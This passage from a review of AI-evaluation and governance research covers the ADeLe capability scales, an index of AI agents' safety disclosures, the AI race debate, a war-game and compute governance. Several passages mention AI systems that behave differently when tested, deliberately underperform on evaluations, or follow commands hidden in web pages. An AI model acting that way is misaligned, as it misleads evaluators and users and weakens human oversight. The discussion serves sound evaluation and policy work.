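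The ratings can also be used to check benchmarks. A Chinese civil service exam that AI researchers use to test logical reasoning also requires a lot of knowledge and several other abilities, so a low score need not mean weak logic. In a 2026 blog post, the ADeLe Team scores 14 benchmarks on how well they measure what their makers say they measure, and nine of them get zero. The team also thinks ADeLe can settle arguments about whether AI can reason, because researchers who disagreed had used tests of very different difficulty. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another.

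### How far can users trust the ratings?

ADeLe depends on GPT-4o to rate questions sensibly. To check this, five people rated a sample and then discussed their ratings until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs, which is high, although five is a small panel.

Other research gives some reason for caution about using AI to rate difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models are bad at judging how hard exam questions are for students, and that larger models tend to agree with one another instead of with the students. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), AI ratings of difficulty became a worse guide as the models under study improved. These results may not apply to ADeLe, because those experiments were about difficulty in general, while ADeLe's raters get a detailed description of every level.

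A consistent error in the ratings would do little harm to the predictions, because the assessor learns how each rating relates to success, whatever the rating measures, but it would do more harm to the explanations. If GPT-4o confuses logic with abstraction, a user who reads that a model is weak in logic will draw the wrong conclusion. And if a newer model replaces GPT-4o as the rater, someone has to check that level 4 still means the same thing.

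Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict success almost as well as all 18. The main argument for the other 12 is therefore that they help explain success, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for prediction.

The top of the scales is a more urgent problem. The set had few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models of early 2025 got many of those right. The method can report an ability above 5 only by extending the curve past the data. To make the curve come down at all, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20, where success is zero, and give it half of the total weight. The result for a very strong model then depends partly on where they put that point. They propose a second set of scales, from 5 to "10+", for the hardest questions. AI has advanced a great deal since early 2025, so without such an extension, researchers can't learn much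 from ADeLe about the limits of today's best models.

ADeLe also treats a model's answers as a true measure of its ability. Some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and one that deliberately did badly would get a low ability score. A clumsy attempt might produce an odd curve, with failures on easy questions and successes on hard ones. But a model that failed only above a certain level would look just like a weaker model. The assessor would not help, because it is trained only on the model's test answers. The scales also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for these "propensities", which would matter more for safety.

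The ADeLe Team argues that its rivals have worse problems. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task takes a human, which resembles just one of ADeLe's 18 scales. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, but a model's position on it can shift when the group adds other models. Experts assign the levels on the OECD's scales instead of deriving them from test results. These criticisms are reasonable, but they come from a competitor, and a single number is much easier for a policymaker to use. The team concedes that the OECD's approach is simpler, and that the choice of scales matters less than testing whether they predict anything.

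Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to pick smaller sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. In 2026 the ADeLe Team asked outsiders to help build newer versions because much more powerful models and agents had come out since the first version.

### What developers disclose about AI agents

ADeLe's questions are all text, and few involve the kind of work agents do. An agent can also cause harm directly, for instance by deleting files or buying the wrong thing. Its behaviour depends on its tools, its memory and the software around the model, so a test of the model alone can miss important risks.

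*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked at what companies publish about AI agents. Lead author Leon Staufer lists the University of Cambridge as an affiliation but doesn't name a centre, so the paper alone does not establish a link to CFI. The other authors are at institutions including MIT, Harvard and Stanford.

They used language models to search for candidates for the index and found 95. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task on its own, pursue complex goals, change things in the outside world and handle vague instructions. It also had to be important, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion or many people searched for it. And it had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat products such as ChatGPT Agent, five that mainly operate a browser or computer,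 and 13 that businesses use to automate work.

The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information for each agent, from its price and underlying model to whether a user can stop it midway. They relied on public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The results on safety were poor:

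- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests.
- For 23, the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders.
- Only four had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

These figures count agents, not companies, and OpenAI has two of the four safety documents. They also measure only what companies disclose, which may leave out some of their tests. Even so, nine of the agents had published capability scores, often without any safety results, so some developers are clearly choosing what to report. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about their safety.

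Some of the agents with the most freedom had the least documentation. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries on without asking for approval once a user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing. Security researchers had shown in 2025 that Comet could follow commands in text hidden on a web page.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory. A rule would have to specify who does the testing, because several companies often share responsibility for one agent. HubSpot, for example, sells tools for building business agents that run on OpenAI's models, and its customers decide what those agents may do. OpenAI can test the model and HubSpot can test its tools, but neither can test every agent customers might build.

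## What do they say about the AI race and how to restrain it?

American companies and investors often oppose safety rules by warning that China would win the AI race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which became a book chapter in 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China has not entered the race Americans describe, and that talk of a race could start one.

The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Believers in the race expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, and think the first country to get there will permanently dominate the others.

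### The argument that the race is a fiction

The argument has four premises:

1. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.
2. China's government is not trying to win a race to AGI.
3. The story that it is comes mostly from Americans, many of whom gain from it.
4. If enough powerful people believe the story, the two countries may really start to race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national target. The leaders mainly want businesses to adopt AI, so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

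Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its March 2026 five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want AGI, but they have far less money to spend on it. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

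Public plans can't rule out a secret programme. The evidence about computing power is stronger, because a government would struggle to hide data centres on that scale. The two articles are not independent, though, because one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article.

American aims are less clear than talk of a race suggests. Officials under President Biden feared that China would reach AGI first, and limited chip exports partly for that reason. Several of President Trump's advisers don't believe AGI is near. For them, winning means getting the rest of the world to use American technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that a race to AGI is happening, but between American companies.

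For years, those companies have used China as an argument to get what they want. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan.

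This history is a reason to check the companies' claims, but a claim can be true even if people profit from it. The argument that the race is a fiction therefore depends on the evidence about China.

The idea that talk of an AI race could cause one is older than the 2025 paper. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (*An AI race for strategic advantage*, 2018) looked at the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of a real race, such as cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. For example, American officials who believe the rhetoric might loosen safety rules and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials might see this as an attempt to dominate them and put more into catching up, which the Americans would then treat as proof that they were right.

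A little evidence supports the middle of this chain. The Trump administration's AI plan, released in July 2025, opened with a line about a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was in Shanghai at the time, heard a Chinese participant at a meeting complain that the line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. But one remark can't show that Chinese policy changed.

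### The case for staying ahead

The best argument for racing holds regardless of what China wants today. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon let authoritarian governments repress people on an unprecedented scale, and could change the balance of power between countries. China's leaders could also become interested in AGI once they see what it can do, in which case their current lack of interest is a chance to build a lead.

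Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would also make AI safer. In his view, a country could slow down at the most dangerous moment and spend the time on safety only if its rivals were far behind.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) answer this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They agree that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in America too. They doubt that China would wait while its rival gained a decisive advantage, and think a race would make a war over Taiwan more likely. They also argue that a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

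This last objection is the strongest, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's point about American companies reinforces it. OpenAI could be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and still be afraid to slow down because of Anthropic or Google. Aschenbrenner's plan needs both a lead over China and some way of restraining American companies.

Events in 2026 so far support the claim that China's government is not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reached the same view in October. In July China formed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to promote AI governance. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that China wants to cooperate on risks. The Irish Times' *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026) presents it as a bid for power, though it could easily be both.

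American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee (Fortune, 2026), which is odd if the two countries are racing for world dominance. Yet in September 2026 he was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and playing down calls to slow AI development. Despite this talk of a race, he was due to discuss AI security with Xi Jinping at the White House that month, according to Rapley (2026) in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*.

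"Fiction" is too strong a word for the wider competition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that Chinese developers are competing hard in other ways, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call some rivalry inevitable. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that the story could come true is plausible but still a prediction, because nobody has yet shown that American rhetoric made China change course.

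### Intelligence Rising

Avin and colleagues have used a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, to explore what might happen if the race is real. The game grew out of an exercise that Avin and two Oxford researchers tried in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three main facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

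A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Baidu. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but everyone can lose together.

In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. Research moves the team along two paths, one for language and knowledge of the world and the other for learning to act in complex environments. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using each team's budget and its scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

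Teams stole each other's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game. Companies told governments they cared about safety but often neglected it. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and a losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Governments tended to act late and found cooperation difficult. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down.

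Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried that fear of losing a race could start a war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

These storylines are not forecasts. Avin and the other two facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and then wrote the paper, and they admit that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Only 17 of the 43 games had written reports. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* illustrates the facilitator's influence with a session in Paris, where the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If an invasion had followed, it would have reflected the facilitator's beliefs about Taiwan and given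 no evidence of what China would do.

The players were also an unusual group. Almost half the games took place in Britain and none in China, though some players may have joined the eight online games from there. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese team was generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk than the American one, but this may reflect how people in Britain imagine China more than China itself.

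The game can't help settle the dispute over Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper either, because every team, including China's, starts out trying to build the most advanced AI. But it can show players how a sensible move by one team looks threatening to another, and reveal consequences they hadn't thought of. It could also expose a weak plan. If players easily find a way to cheat on a proposed treaty, its drafters should fix the problem, even if no real government would cheat in quite that way.

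### Controlling AI through its chips

In the games, every team tries to collect computing power, and disruptions to the supply of chips slow AI down without stopping it. Belfield of CFI and Avin wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) with 17 others. The paper covers how governments could use this dependence on chips, and argues that computing power is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Five of the 19 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, a company that rules on computing power would affect.

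They give four reasons:

- **Compute is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- **It is excludable.** A government can stop someone from getting a chip, but it can't easily take back an algorithm that is already on the internet.
- **It is quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and work out how many operations they perform.
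- **A few companies control the supply.** Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs for the job.

Governments could use compute to see what developers are doing, for example by making them report large training runs or by keeping a register of advanced chips. They could direct compute towards useful work, for example by giving university researchers cheap access. They could also enforce limits, by refusing chips to a reckless developer or requiring several parties to approve a very large training run.

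Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could invade people's privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them. They want governments to exempt small-scale computing from the controls and review them regularly. Some of the ideas need basic research before anyone can use them.

Another difficulty is that export controls work only as long as a government wants to use them. The United States could have kept H200 chips from China but chose to allow their sale for a fee.

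#### The efficiency objection

The most serious objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute would soon miss models as capable as the ones it was written for.

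This has already started to happen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 as its threshold, and so did Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked.

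Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. Compute may be easy to measure from inside the data centre, but if outsiders can't estimate it well, regulators would need reports from developers or the right to inspect them.

The best reply is that better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. If a new method makes training six times cheaper, a company with 100,000 chips can still train a more capable model than one with 1,000. The most dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first at a few large developers, and governments that watch those developers will have some time to prepare before the abilities become cheap. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better methods takes many experiments, and companies with more chips can run more of them. Regulators could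 track a company's total stock of chips instead of the size of each training run.

This reply works better for monitoring than for prohibition. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, chip controls can delay dangerous AI but can't prevent it, and their value depends on what governments do with the extra time.

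### A seat on the EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act already partly addresses the efficiency objection. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

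Three CFI researchers joined that panel in June 2026: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who worked on the ADeLe tests. Two other members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to be at CFI, according to the University of Cambridge. The panel's 60 members have nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on how to classify and test general-purpose models, and it can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel cannot fine a company or take a model off the market. An alert allows the Commission to investigate, but the Commission decides whether to act.

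Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so the three do not represent Cambridge. Their seats show that the Commission values their expertise, but not that they have changed European policy. Better evidence of influence would be an alert that led the Commission to act, or official test methods that adopted something like ADeLe's scales.

The same caution applies to compute governance. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 and set its 10^26 threshold a year later, and EU negotiators agreed on theirs in December 2023. Sastry and colleagues didn't publish their paper until February 2024, so it can't have caused these policies, although some of its authors had been working on the subject for years. The panel's influence may be even harder to trace because its members have signed declarations of confidentiality, so outsiders may see what the Commission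 decides without learning whose advice it took.
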